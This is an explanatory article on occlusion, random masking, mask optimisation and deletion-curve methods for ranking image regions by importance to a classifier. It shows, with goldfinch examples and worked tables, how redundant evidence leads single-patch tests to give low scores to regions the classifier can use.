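# Occlusion and patch-deletion tests of feature importance, and how redundancy distorts them

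## What it means for an image region to matter to a classifier

Occlusion and patch-deletion tests estimate which parts of a picture an image classifier depends on. A tester hides part of the picture, runs the classifier again and records how far its confidence in the answer falls. Parts whose loss causes a larger fall rank higher. The basic test needs no access to the classifier's internals, so it works on almost any model. Researchers use these tests to explain single predictions and to grade other explanation methods, such as saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on an output.

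An image often contains more than one piece of evidence for the same label. A European goldfinch has a red face and a broad yellow bar across a black wing, and a birdwatcher can identify the species from either marking. If a classifier can too, covering the wing may barely change its confidence, because the head is still visible. Whether that makes the wing unimportant depends on what "important" means and on how the classifier computes its confidence from the pixels.

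### From pixels to a confidence

An image classifier is a function, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels enters the network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from the previous set. The activations of one layer together form that layer's representation of the picture. A forward pass is one complete run from pixels to scores. Training fixes the weights, which determine what each layer computes. An ordinary occlusion test changes the picture and leaves the weights unchanged.

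The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. In most classifiers it is a weighted sum,

z(c) = w(c) · h + b(c),

where h is the list of final activations, w(c) holds the weights for class c and b(c) is a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(c) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(k), with the sum running over all classes k.

The confidence is the probability p(c) that the network outputs for the class in question. It may not match how often the network is right.

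An occlusion test that measures confidence can miss a large change in the logits, because confidence depends only on the gaps between logits and flattens out near one. If "goldfinch" leads its only serious rival by 10 logits, the confidence is about 0.99995. If the lead shrinks by 40%, to 6 logits, the confidence is still about 0.9975, a drop of only a quarter of a percentage point. A test that measures the logit can also miss large changes in the activations h, because the logit is a weighted sum of them and stays the same if the weighted changes cancel.

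### How a network holds information about a patch

Here, a patch is a small region of the image, usually one cell of a regular grid, that a tester hides or keeps as a unit. Two families of network handle a patch's contents differently.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Each activation in an early layer depends on a small window of pixels, called its receptive field. Receptive fields widen with depth because each layer combines neighbouring activations from the layer below. The activations keep the spatial layout of the picture, so in the early layers, information about the wing is at the positions over the wing. Covering the wing can change only the activations whose receptive fields touch it, which are a small block in the early layers and much of the map in the late ones. Many convolutional classifiers then average each feature over all positions before the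 last layer. This combines information about the yellow bar and the red face into one list of numbers, without their locations.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which first cuts a picture into squares. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 squares if each is 16 pixels wide. The network flattens each square into a list of numbers, maps that list to a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the base model) and adds a code for the square's position. The result is a token. The network also adds one extra vector to the sequence, the class token, which does not come from any square.

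The tokens exchange information through self-attention. In each attention step, the network adds to every token a weighted mixture of all the tokens' contents, using weights it computes separately for each token. A small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the classifier computes its logits from the class token alone. Information from the wing can therefore affect the confidence only if it reaches the class token, directly or through other tokens.

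Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that convolutional networks have locality built into every layer, whereas self-attention is global. Covering one square can therefore alter every token after a single layer. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) describes vision transformers as gathering information from the whole image early on but still preserving where it came from. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that the last layer mixes the tokens thoroughly, leaving them all with roughly the same content.

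When a tester paints over a square of the image, the square's token remains and now carries the fill, meaning whatever replaced the hidden pixels. Attention weights add up to one, so if the filled token gets less weight than the wing did, the other tokens together get more. This is one way the bird's head could make up for a missing wing in a transformer, but the arithmetic alone doesn't show that a given trained network works this way.

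### Necessary, sufficient, used

Someone who asks whether the wing is important may be asking any of these:

- Is it necessary? The prediction fails when the tester hides the wing and keeps the rest.
- Is it sufficient? The prediction survives when the tester keeps the wing and hides the rest.
- Does the network use it? In the forward pass on the untouched picture, information from the wing contributes to the goldfinch logit.

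Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define the first two precisely by treating every pixel as either on (original value) or off (masked). A sufficient explanation is a set of pixels that yields the original top class when every other pixel is off. A necessary explanation is a set of pixels that changes the top class when it is switched off and every other pixel is on. In both cases the set must be minimal, meaning that no pixel can be dropped from it. These basic definitions depend only on which class ranks first, so a sufficient set may produce "goldfinch" with far lower confidence than the whole image does.

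*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity by the size of the output instead. A region is sufficient, to within a tolerance ε, if keeping it alone gives an output within ε of the original. It is necessary, to within ε, if removing it brings the output within ε of the model's output when the whole image is removed. This standard for necessity is demanding. If covering the wing cuts the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 while "goldfinch" still leads, the wing has an effect, but it is not necessary under Kelly and Chockler's definition, nor under this one if the output for a blank image is close to zero. An occlusion score is the fall in confidence when a tester hides one patch and keeps all others. It is best understood as a measure of how necessary the patch is. Sufficiency, necessity and occlusion scores all depend on what the tester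 fills the hidden areas with.

Hiding the wing is the same as showing everything except the wing, so, leaving minimality aside, the wing is necessary exactly when the rest of the picture is insufficient. Suppose the head alone is sufficient. The rest of the picture contains the head, so if adding pixels to a sufficient region never changes the prediction, the rest is sufficient too and the wing is unnecessary. If the wing alone is also sufficient, the head is unnecessary for the same reason, so when two regions that don't overlap are each sufficient, neither is necessary.

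Logicians call a classifier monotonic if adding more pixels of the original picture to a sufficient set never changes the predicted class. Kelly and Chockler stress that image classifiers are not monotonic, since adding even a few pixels can change the class. With a real network, then, someone has to check the result for each picture.

In the terms of *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the head and the wing would be "sufficient but unnecessary" causes, although that paper's "regions" are sets of possible inputs, not parts of an image. Another classifier might output "goldfinch" only when the red face and the yellow bar both appear, which would make each necessary but neither sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) draws the same contrast for components inside a network, with an OR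 gate for the first case and an AND gate for the second, and warns that passing one kind of test does not imply passing the other.

Whether a classifier uses a region is a harder question, and philosophers studied this kind of problem long before occlusion tests existed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies their standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and it shatters. In a case of overdetermination, both rocks strike together. The bottle would have broken even if one had missed, yet it seems wrong to say that neither rock broke it. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed.

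Both patterns can produce the same outputs. Let H be 1 when the red face is visible and 0 when it is not, and let W do the same for the wing bar. One toy classifier computes min(1, H + W), which adds the two signals and caps the total at 1. Another computes H + (1 − H) × W, which uses the wing bar only when the red face is not visible.

| Picture | Output of both classifiers | Wing signal entering the capped sum | Wing signal let through by the head-first rule |
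| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head and wing visible | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head hidden | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wing hidden | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two classifiers give the same outputs on all four pictures, so hiding the head or the wing and recording only the answer cannot tell them apart. On the untouched picture, the head-first rule multiplies the wing's signal by zero. The wing is an unused backup in that pass, so a low rank for it is fair. The capped sum adds the wing's signal on the same terms as the head's. Most people would say that this classifier uses the wing, though someone could object that the cap discards the surplus. That dispute is about the definition of "use", so more measurements of the output will not settle it.

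Inspecting the network's activations only partly shows whether a region matters. If the activations change when the tester covers the wing, the wing's pixels evidently affect them, but the logit may not depend on that change. Altering the activations directly is a stronger test, though its results can also be ambiguous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives as one reason for caution that a network may contain several redundant circuits (groups of components that each carry out the same task), and it says a claim about what a network uses should rest on a pattern of different interventions.

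### Redundancy in the picture and redundancy in the network

Evidence redundancy means that two or more regions of the image can each support the same prediction, as the goldfinch's head and wing do. Representational redundancy means that the network holds the same class information in several internal places, so losing one copy changes the output little. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) similarly define redundancy within a layer as features replicated across parts of the representation, so that one part can work as well as the whole.

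Redundancy in the image and redundancy in the network can each occur without the other. A network might have a single goldfinch unit that responds to either the head or the wing and is the only input to the goldfinch logit. Covering one region leaves the unit active, but silencing the unit removes the prediction, so the image is redundant and the network is not. Conversely, a goldfinch behind a fence post might show only its head, and the network might spread the information from the head over hundreds of neurons. Silencing one neuron then has almost no effect, but covering the head removes all the evidence. Ordinary training methods can encourage this duplication within the network. Dropout, for example, switches off neurons at random during training. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) explains that this favours duplication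 because information held by only one neuron is lost whenever that neuron is off.

Redundancy in the image and redundancy inside the network interfere with different experiments. Covering a patch removes its content from every internal copy at once, so if the prediction survives, another region of the image must be supplying the evidence. Internal copies interfere when an experimenter switches off activations one at a time, because the remaining copies can still carry the information.

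Counting copies can also mislead, because being available from several sources and being safe from the loss of one are different properties. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) define a separate measure of each, averaged over many inputs. In the formulas, I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, X is all the sources together, Xᵢ is a single source, and Y is the target. The average degree of redundancy, Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(X; Y), is the number of sources that can each supply a typical piece of information alone. The average degree of vulnerability, Σ I(Xᵢ; Y | all other sources) / I(X; Y), is the number of sources whose individual loss would remove that information. Three perfect copies have a redundancy of 3 and a vulnerability of 0. If the target is instead the exclusive-or of three independent random bits, no bit reveals anything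 without the other two, so redundancy is 0 and vulnerability is 3.

Tests that show or hide one region at a time can miss information that depends on combinations of regions. Suppose that a bird's head, wing and tail are each inconclusive alone, but any two of them identify the species. No single region is sufficient, and none is necessary because the other two still identify the species. Both tests would therefore score all three regions at zero.

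These measures describe what an ideal decoder could recover. As Gutknecht and colleagues note, a trained network's frozen weights may not be able to use a surviving copy of the evidence. A birdwatcher could identify a goldfinch from a yellow wing bar, but the bar gives a classifier a second source of evidence only if its weights make the bar raise the goldfinch logit.

Suppose a tester covers the wing and the confidence stays at 0.97, and covering a patch of empty sky also leaves it at 0.97. A ranking based on confidence puts both regions at the bottom, even though the wing may have contributed a great deal to the original prediction and the sky nothing. The head may have compensated for the missing wing, and the activations inside the network may have shifted considerably while producing the same answer. If reliance means necessity, the wing's low rank is correct. If it means use in the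 original forward pass, the ranking may have put the wing below a region the network relied on less, and the tester can't tell from the confidence alone whether it has.

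## How occlusion, masking and patch deletion rank regions

The goldfinch's wing ranked at the bottom because the tester hid only the wing. In other procedures, the tester hides half the picture at random, searches for the smallest region whose loss destroys the prediction, or removes patches one after another without putting any back. These procedures can rank the wing differently, even with the same classifier and picture. In the formulas below, f(x) is the classifier's measured output for one class on picture x, either the confidence or the logit, and x∖P is the same picture with patch P filled in.

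### Hiding one patch at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a network located the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture, ran the network with the square at each position and plotted the probability of the correct class against its position. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also plotted the top label, which changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left a ball in view. The paper shows three such pictures, so it illustrates the method more than it measures how well it works.

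Written as a formula, the occlusion score is

s(P) = f(x) − f(x∖P).

The tester runs the model on the untouched picture, then fills one patch and runs it again. The patch's score is the first output minus the second, so a negative score means that filling the patch raised the output. The tester then restores the patch and repeats the test on the next one. If patches overlap, the tester can give each pixel the average score of the patches that covered it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the occlusion score measures a patch's contribution only when all the other patches are present, whereas a Shapley value averages the patch's contribution over many combinations of patches.

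For a square picture n pixels wide, a patch k pixels wide and a stride (the distance between neighbouring positions) of s pixels, the test takes ((n − k)/s + 1)² forward passes, plus one for the untouched picture. Without that extra pass, a 224-pixel picture takes 196 passes with 16-pixel patches side by side, and 441 with a 64-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time. The number of passes rises quickly as the stride shrinks. An older release of MONAI, a software library for medical imaging, centres a 15-pixel box on every pixel by default, which takes 50,176 passes for a 224-pixel greyscale picture.

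#### Patch size and stride

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, varied the width of the hidden window in tests on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They were surprised that removing even a single pixel had a measurable effect, although the resulting map was hard to interpret. Wider windows gave smoother maps, and very wide ones gave blurry maps. The maps for different widths were not simply averages of one another.

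Redundancy is one reason a region's score depends on the patch width. Suppose a network can recognise a dog from either eye. A small patch over one eye scores zero because the other eye is still visible, while a patch wide enough to cover both scores highly. If the network needs both eyes, each small patch gets the full score and the wide one gets no more. The patch width therefore determines whether the test covers both pieces of evidence at once, and a region that looks unimportant with a 16-pixel patch may look essential with a 64-pixel one.

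The stride also matters because it affects whether any single patch covers a whole feature. If a marking 16 pixels wide is centered where four cells of a 16-pixel grid meet, each patch hides only a quarter of it. Halving the stride to 8 pixels adds a position that covers the whole marking, but raises the number of positions from 196 to 729.

The user also chooses what to fill the covered region with. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later version that uses random pixel values. MONAI's default is the image's average value. The classifier may respond to any of these fills, so none of them is neutral.

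#### Logit or confidence

Software differs on which output to measure. Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity* page, the documentation of another explanation library, defines the score with the logit, while the MONAI code records probabilities. The choice can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, the classifier has only two classes, goldfinch and siskin, and the two birds have similar beaks:

| Picture | Goldfinch logit | Siskin logit | Goldfinch confidence | Fall in logit | Fall in confidence |
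| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | 8 | 4 | 0.982 | – | – |
| Beak hidden | 6 | 2 | 0.982 | 2 | 0 |
| Red face hidden | 7.5 | 6 | 0.818 | 0.5 | 0.164 |

Removing the beak lowers the goldfinch logit four times as much as removing the face. It doesn't change the confidence, because the siskin logit falls by the same amount. The logit reflects the evidence for a goldfinch, whereas the confidence reflects how much stronger that evidence is than the evidence for a siskin.

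Zintgraf and colleagues found this pattern in a real network. For a picture of elephants, AlexNet's top three classes were each a type of elephant. The maps for the three logits looked similar because the same features support all three classes. The maps for the three probabilities differed, and the ears stood out as the feature that separated the top class from the other two.

A tester can also measure activations inside the network, before the output. Zeiler and Fergus recorded the total activity of one late feature map (the activations of a single filter across all positions) as the grey square moved. On a picture of a car, that feature map responded most to some lettering, but the classifier's output depended most on a wheel. In *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, Valois, Niinuma and Fukui rank regions entirely by the change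 in the final activations. They make several altered copies of the picture, for example with shifted colours, and collect the activations with and without the region hidden. They then summarise each collection as a low-dimensional subspace and score the region by the angles between the two subspaces. A region can score high even if hiding it does not change the confidence, so this method may rank a redundant wing well above a patch of sky, whether or not the answer depends on the activations that changed.

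### Averaging over what the patch might have contained

A grey square replaces the patch with one arbitrary content. Prediction difference analysis, which Zintgraf and colleagues adapted to images from earlier work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, replaces it with many plausible ones and averages the results. The aim is to estimate the classifier's confidence when the contents of the patch are unknown:

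p(c | x without P) = Σ p(v | surroundings) × p(c | x with v in P),

where the sum runs over the possible contents v. Nobody can run every possible content, so the method uses samples. In the standard setting it works like this:

1. Take a patch of 10 × 10 pixels and the 14 × 14 window around it.
2. Draw ten new contents for the patch from a statistical model of image patches (a multivariate normal distribution), given the surrounding pixels in the window.
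3. Run the classifier on each of the ten pictures and average the ten confidences.
4. Compare that average with the original confidence, then repeat for every possible patch position and give each pixel the average score of the patches that contained it.

The comparison in the fourth step uses the logarithm of the odds instead of the confidence itself:

score(P) = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without P), with odds = p / (1 − p).

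The log-odds score avoids much of the flattening near a confidence of one. Shrinking the goldfinch's lead from 10 logits to 6 hardly changes the confidence but gives a log-odds score of about 5.8. A positive score means evidence for the class, and a negative score means evidence against it. For a picture of a cockatoo, the facial features counted for the class and parts of the body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues thought the body was probably evidence for the network's second-ranked class, white wolf.

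The procedure is slow. A 10-pixel patch can take 215² = 46,225 positions on a 224-pixel picture, and ten samples at each position require about 462,000 forward passes. Using a graphics processor, Zintgraf and colleagues needed an average of 20 minutes per picture for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG. GoogLeNet and VGG are the larger convolutional networks.

Prediction difference analysis deliberately lowers the scores of some redundant pixels. A pixel scores highly only if it affects the prediction and cannot easily be predicted from its neighbours. In the middle of a goldfinch's yellow wing bar, most sampled replacements would also be yellow, so the confidence would hardly change. Zintgraf and colleagues call such pixels redundant, meaning that they are predictable from nearby pixels. The red face, however, lies outside the 14-pixel window around a wing patch and stays visible in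 every sample, so it can keep the confidence up just as it does when a grey square covers the wing.

### Hiding many patches at random

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dropped the rule that everything else stays visible. Their method, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides about half of the picture at a time:

1. Make a grid of 7 × 7 cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability.
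2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to a little more than the size of the picture, then crop it at a random offset so that the cells fall in slightly different places each time.
3. Multiply the picture by this mask, which sets the hidden areas to zero, and record the confidence.
4. Repeat thousands of times and average the masks, giving each mask a weight equal to the confidence it produced.

The score of pixel i is the average confidence over the masks M in which that pixel is visible:

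S(i) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(i) = 1] ≈ Σ f(x ⊙ Mⱼ) Mⱼ(i) / (N × E[M(i)]),

where ⊙ multiplies the picture and the mask pixel by pixel, and the sum runs over the N sampled masks. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes, reading the score as an average over visible pixels is exact only for masks of zeros and ones. The enlarged masks have soft edges with values in between.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, so each map required that many forward passes. The coarse grid limits the number of possible masks, which makes the average easier to estimate. It also avoids isolated black pixels, which can sharply change a classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the object. Some maps still contained background noise, which Petsiuk and colleagues attributed partly to the limited number of samples.

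RISE and single-patch occlusion treat duplicated evidence differently. For example, the capped-sum classifier min(1, H + W) outputs 1 if the head or the wing is visible. Hiding any one of the head, the wing and the sky leaves the output at 1, so occlusion scores all three at zero. RISE scores a region by averaging the output over random masks that leave it visible. If each region is visible half the time, independently of the others, the head and the wing each score 1, because the output is 1 whenever either is visible. The sky ranks below them at 0.75, because the head and the wing are both hidden in a quarter of the masks that leave the sky visible.

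That doesn't prove the network used the wing in the original pass, because the head-first classifier gets the same RISE scores. RISE measures how much a region helps on average when much of the picture is missing. To draw conclusions about the untouched picture, a tester has to assume that the classifier works similarly on pictures that are half black.

### Searching for the smallest region

Instead of testing patches that someone has laid out in advance, a tester can let an optimiser choose the region. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, gave every pixel a mask value m between 0 (fully deleted) and 1 (kept), and set up two opposite searches, which they call games:

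- Deletion game: minimise λ × Σ(1 − m) + f(masked picture). The search deletes as little as possible while pushing the confidence down.
- Preservation game: minimise λ × Σ m − f(masked picture). The search keeps as little as possible while holding the confidence up.

The number λ sets how heavily a larger region is penalised. In the deletion game, the optimiser starts from the smallest centred circle that suppresses nearly all of the score, then adjusts the mask over 300 steps. Each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to compute gradients (how the output would respond to small changes in the mask), so this search needs some access to the classifier's internals, while occlusion does not. A coarse mask, a smoothness penalty and small random shifts discourage masks that exploit quirks of the network. Without them, one optimised mask had swirls along the rim of a cup.

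The optimiser's starting mask probably matters when evidence is redundant. If an untouched image has two regions that are each sufficient for the prediction, deleting a little of either may not change the model's confidence, so the gradient gives the optimiser no direction. Starting with both regions masked provides a useful gradient, because restoring either one restores the model's confidence.

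Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call the targets of the two games the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region. In their example, a picture of several seals, the smallest sufficient region shows parts of one seal's face, including its whiskers, and the classifier is over 90% confident in "seal" from that region alone. The smallest destroying region is much larger because it has to cover the evidence from all the seals.

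Redundancy should produce this gap. If several separate regions are each sufficient for the prediction, the preservation game needs to keep only the smallest. The deletion game has to damage all of them, because any region left intact would still support the prediction unless the rest of the altered picture interfered with it. A map from the preservation game alone would therefore leave most of the seals unmarked, even though any of them might have supported the prediction, while a map from the deletion game would mark them all without showing that one was enough.

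The two results are easy to confuse. Fong and Vedaldi call the face of a Pekinese and the upper half of a truck "minimally sufficient parts", but they found them with the deletion game, which shows that blurring the face destroys the prediction. Testing whether the face alone is enough requires hiding the rest of the dog. The deletion game did provide a useful check on another method's map, which had highlighted the truck's back bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the model's confidence in the truck label from 0.717 to 0.850.

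Dabkowski and Gal combined both aims in one objective:

L(M) = λ₁ × roughness(M) + λ₂ × size(M) − log f(picture with only M kept) + λ₃ × f(picture with M removed)^λ₄.

The value is low only when the region is small and smooth, supports the prediction on its own, and destroys the prediction when removed. If a picture contains several seals, the last term pushes the region to cover all of them, so the combined map resembles the destroying region. They also trained a second network to predict the mask directly, using 250,000 pictures for each classifier. After training, each new map took one forward pass of the masking network and no passes of the classifier. Sarpong and Commey caution that the masking network then needs checking as well.

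### Removing patches one after another

Deletion curves began as a way to grade rankings that came from somewhere else. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, needed a way to compare heatmaps without asking people which looked best. They extended a pixel-flipping test by Bach and colleagues, which reversed the values of black-and-white pixels, to regions of colour photographs. The tester takes the regions r₁, r₂, … in order from most to least relevant and destroys them one by one:

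x₀ = x, and xₖ = xₖ₋₁ with region rₖ replaced.

Earlier regions stay destroyed. The score is the average fall from the original output over all L steps,

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], with k running from 0 to L,

which is then averaged over many pictures. AOPC is short for the area over the perturbation curve, so higher is better. The reasoning is that a good ranking puts the regions the classifier needs first, and the output should then fall quickly.

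Samek and colleagues replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values for 100 steps, on 5,040 pictures from each of three datasets. They repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness, which took about 1,000 forward passes per picture and ranking. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, did best on all three datasets. On one dataset, heatmaps made from gradients did worse than a random order. The 100 steps covered only 15.7% of each picture, so the test did not check the order of the remaining 84%, and a redundant region ranked near the bottom would never be replaced.

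Petsiuk and colleagues continued the removal until nothing was left and added the reverse test. For a ranking of N pixels or patches,

deletion area = (1/N) × Σ f(picture with the top k removed),

insertion area = (1/N) × Σ f(blank or blurred picture with the top k restored),

with k running from 1 to N. A low deletion area and a high insertion area count as good. They removed pixels by setting them to zero, because a good classifier could often fill in small blurred areas from the surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred picture, because pasting sharp-edged shapes onto a plain canvas can suggest objects that aren't there. A 224-pixel picture has 50,176 pixels, so removing 224 at a time takes 224 forward passes, and insertion takes as many again.

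On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, against 0.142 and 0.662 for a sliding 64-pixel square. RISE did better on both, but it used 8,000 forward passes, compared with about 441 for the square, and a square that wide can't give a fine ranking.

#### Why the order matters

A single-patch score compares the full picture with a picture that lacks one patch. Each step in a deletion curve compares the picture before and after the tester removes one more patch, so its size depends on which patches are already gone. In the capped-sum classifier, removing either the head or the wing first leaves the output at 1, and removing the other then drops it to 0. The steepest step in a deletion curve therefore doesn't identify the most important patch.

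The curve as a whole can still separate good orders from bad ones:

| Order of importance | Output as patches disappear | Deletion area | Output as patches return | Insertion area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head, wing, sky | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Wing, head, sky | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Head, sky, wing | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Sky, head, wing | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |

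The deletion area is lowest when both head and wing come before the sky. If the head comes first, the wing's position doesn't affect the insertion area, because the head alone brings the output to 1. The ranking head, sky, wing therefore gets a perfect insertion score even though it puts one of the two pieces of evidence last.

A cumulative deletion curve may show that a ranking is poor, but it doesn't correct the ranking. If the order comes from single-patch occlusion, all three patches score zero, and the tie-breaking rule determines the wing's rank.

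A tester can instead build the order during removal, rescoring every remaining patch after each deletion and then removing the one with the largest effect. Once the head is gone, the wing's score rises from 0 to 1, so the tester removes it next. With 196 patches, this takes 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 passes. The first round is still a tie, so the tester can't use its scores to choose the head or the wing over the sky.

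### Variants in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews still include the older procedures. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, presents RISE as a method for any vision model whose internals are inaccessible. The 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey covers all five procedures and describes insertion and deletion curves as a standard way to evaluate other methods.

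Newer methods for vision transformers often work on the tokens. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on ViT-B/16, the base-sized vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. TIS removes whole tokens from the sequence. A transformer can process a shorter sequence, so the removed patch needs no replacement. ViT-CX scores patch tokens by their effect on the output. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA) searches, for each image, for the removal order and patch weights that score best on the evaluation curves.

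Schinagl and colleagues' own method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), trains a network to output a good ranking directly. Sorting normally prevents this kind of training because a tiny change in a score either leaves the order unchanged or changes it abruptly. They replaced the sort with a smooth approximation so that training could adjust the scores to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area. To reduce computation, they ranked grid cells instead of pixels during training and used 16 steps for each curve. The trained network can produce a map in one pass, and a few more optimisation steps can refine it for a particular picture.

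The table gives their results for the predicted class on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, averaged over black, grey and blurred fills:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Seconds per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 1.167 |
| ViT-CX | 0.1750 | 0.5714 | 0.860 |
| MDA | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 13.645 |
| AHA, one pass | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 0.016 |
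| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 0.547 |

One-pass AHA beats TIS on deletion but loses to it on insertion. Refined AHA leads on both, but it optimises these two scores, and Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that they are only proxies for a good explanation. TIS does better than refined AHA on another measure, the average percentage fall in confidence after dimming the areas that a map marks as unimportant (11.2% against 12.5%).

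MDA and AHA produce rankings using what was originally a test of rankings, and this changes how redundant regions are ranked. Schinagl and colleagues give the deletion and insertion areas equal weight in training. In the capped-sum example, the two orders that put both the head and the wing ahead of the sky get the best combined score, whereas single-patch occlusion scores all three at zero.

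## Theory: why redundant patches get low scores

In the capped-sum classifier, single-patch occlusion gave the goldfinch's head and wing scores of zero, even though hiding both lowered the output from 1 to 0. Each score was zero because the test compares the whole picture with the same picture minus one patch, and either marking alone keeps the output at 1. A different patch size might have covered both markings at once, but a better fill would not have helped.

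### Two inputs that can replace each other

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with a small network that in effect computes the same capped sum, min(1, i₁ + i₂), of its two inputs. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a deletion test gives each a score of zero. A gradient-based saliency map also gives both inputs zero, because a small change in either has no effect once the sum exceeds 1.

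Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares the real input with a reference input, here one with both inputs at 0, and requires the contributions to add up to the whole change in output. From the reference to the real input, the sum of the two inputs rises by 2 and the output rises by 1, so DeepLIFT's basic rule gives each input 0.5. DeepLIFT applies such rules layer by layer, so it needs access to the network's internals.

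Single-patch occlusion is the image version of leave-one-out, the name language-model researchers use for removing one component at a time. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe a case where two internal representations play an identical and critical role in a prediction, but the model needs only one of them. Leave-one-out gives each a value of zero, while the Shapley value gives them equal values above zero.

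The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. To apply it to a picture, start with every patch hidden and reveal the patches one at a time in some order. A patch's contribution is the rise in output when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(patches before i, plus i) − v(patches before i)],

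where n is the number of patches, v(S) is the output when only the patches in S are visible, and the sum runs over all n! orders.

This average includes the occlusion score, which is the patch's contribution when it appears last. That happens in one of every n orders, so on a grid of 196 patches the occlusion score has a weight of 1/196. Contributions to less complete pictures make up the rest. The occlusion score still equals the Shapley value if the output is a plain sum of separate contributions, because each patch then adds the same amount whenever it appears. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore go too far when they conclude from this split that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values outside a degenerate case.

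*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) makes the same comparison for investment strategies. In its example, either of two features delivers the full performance of 1, alone or with the other. Leaving out one feature at a time gives each a score of 0, so the scores sum to less than 1. Adding each one alone to an empty strategy gives each a score of 1, so they sum to more than 1. Adding them in sequence gives 1 to whichever comes first and 0 to the other. Averaging over both orders gives the Shapley values, 0.5 each.

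If an image has n interchangeable patches and any one of them is enough to produce the full output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/n, which shrinks gradually as n grows. A patch's occlusion score, by contrast, is 1 if it is the only one and 0 as soon as there is a second. Search experiments address how many real images contain such duplicates.

Trained networks can behave this way internally. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports an experiment on transformers trained to sort, in which switching off components of one type individually reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1% per component, while switching them off together reduced it by 43.8%. The experiment removed parts of the network rather than parts of an image, so it demonstrates representational redundancy, but the same arithmetic applies to redundant patches.

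### A worked example with three patches

Suppose a picture has three patches. A and B each contain enough evidence for the label, and C adds a little. The classifier's confidence depends on which are visible:

| Visible patches | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 |
| C only | 0.10 |
| A, B, or both | 0.90 |
| C with A, B, or both | 0.95 |

Hiding A leaves B and C visible, and the confidence stays at 0.95, so A's occlusion score is 0. B's score is 0 for the same reason. Hiding C lowers the confidence to 0.90, so C gets the highest score, 0.05. But hiding A and B together lowers the confidence to 0.10, a drop of 0.85 that none of the three scores reflects.

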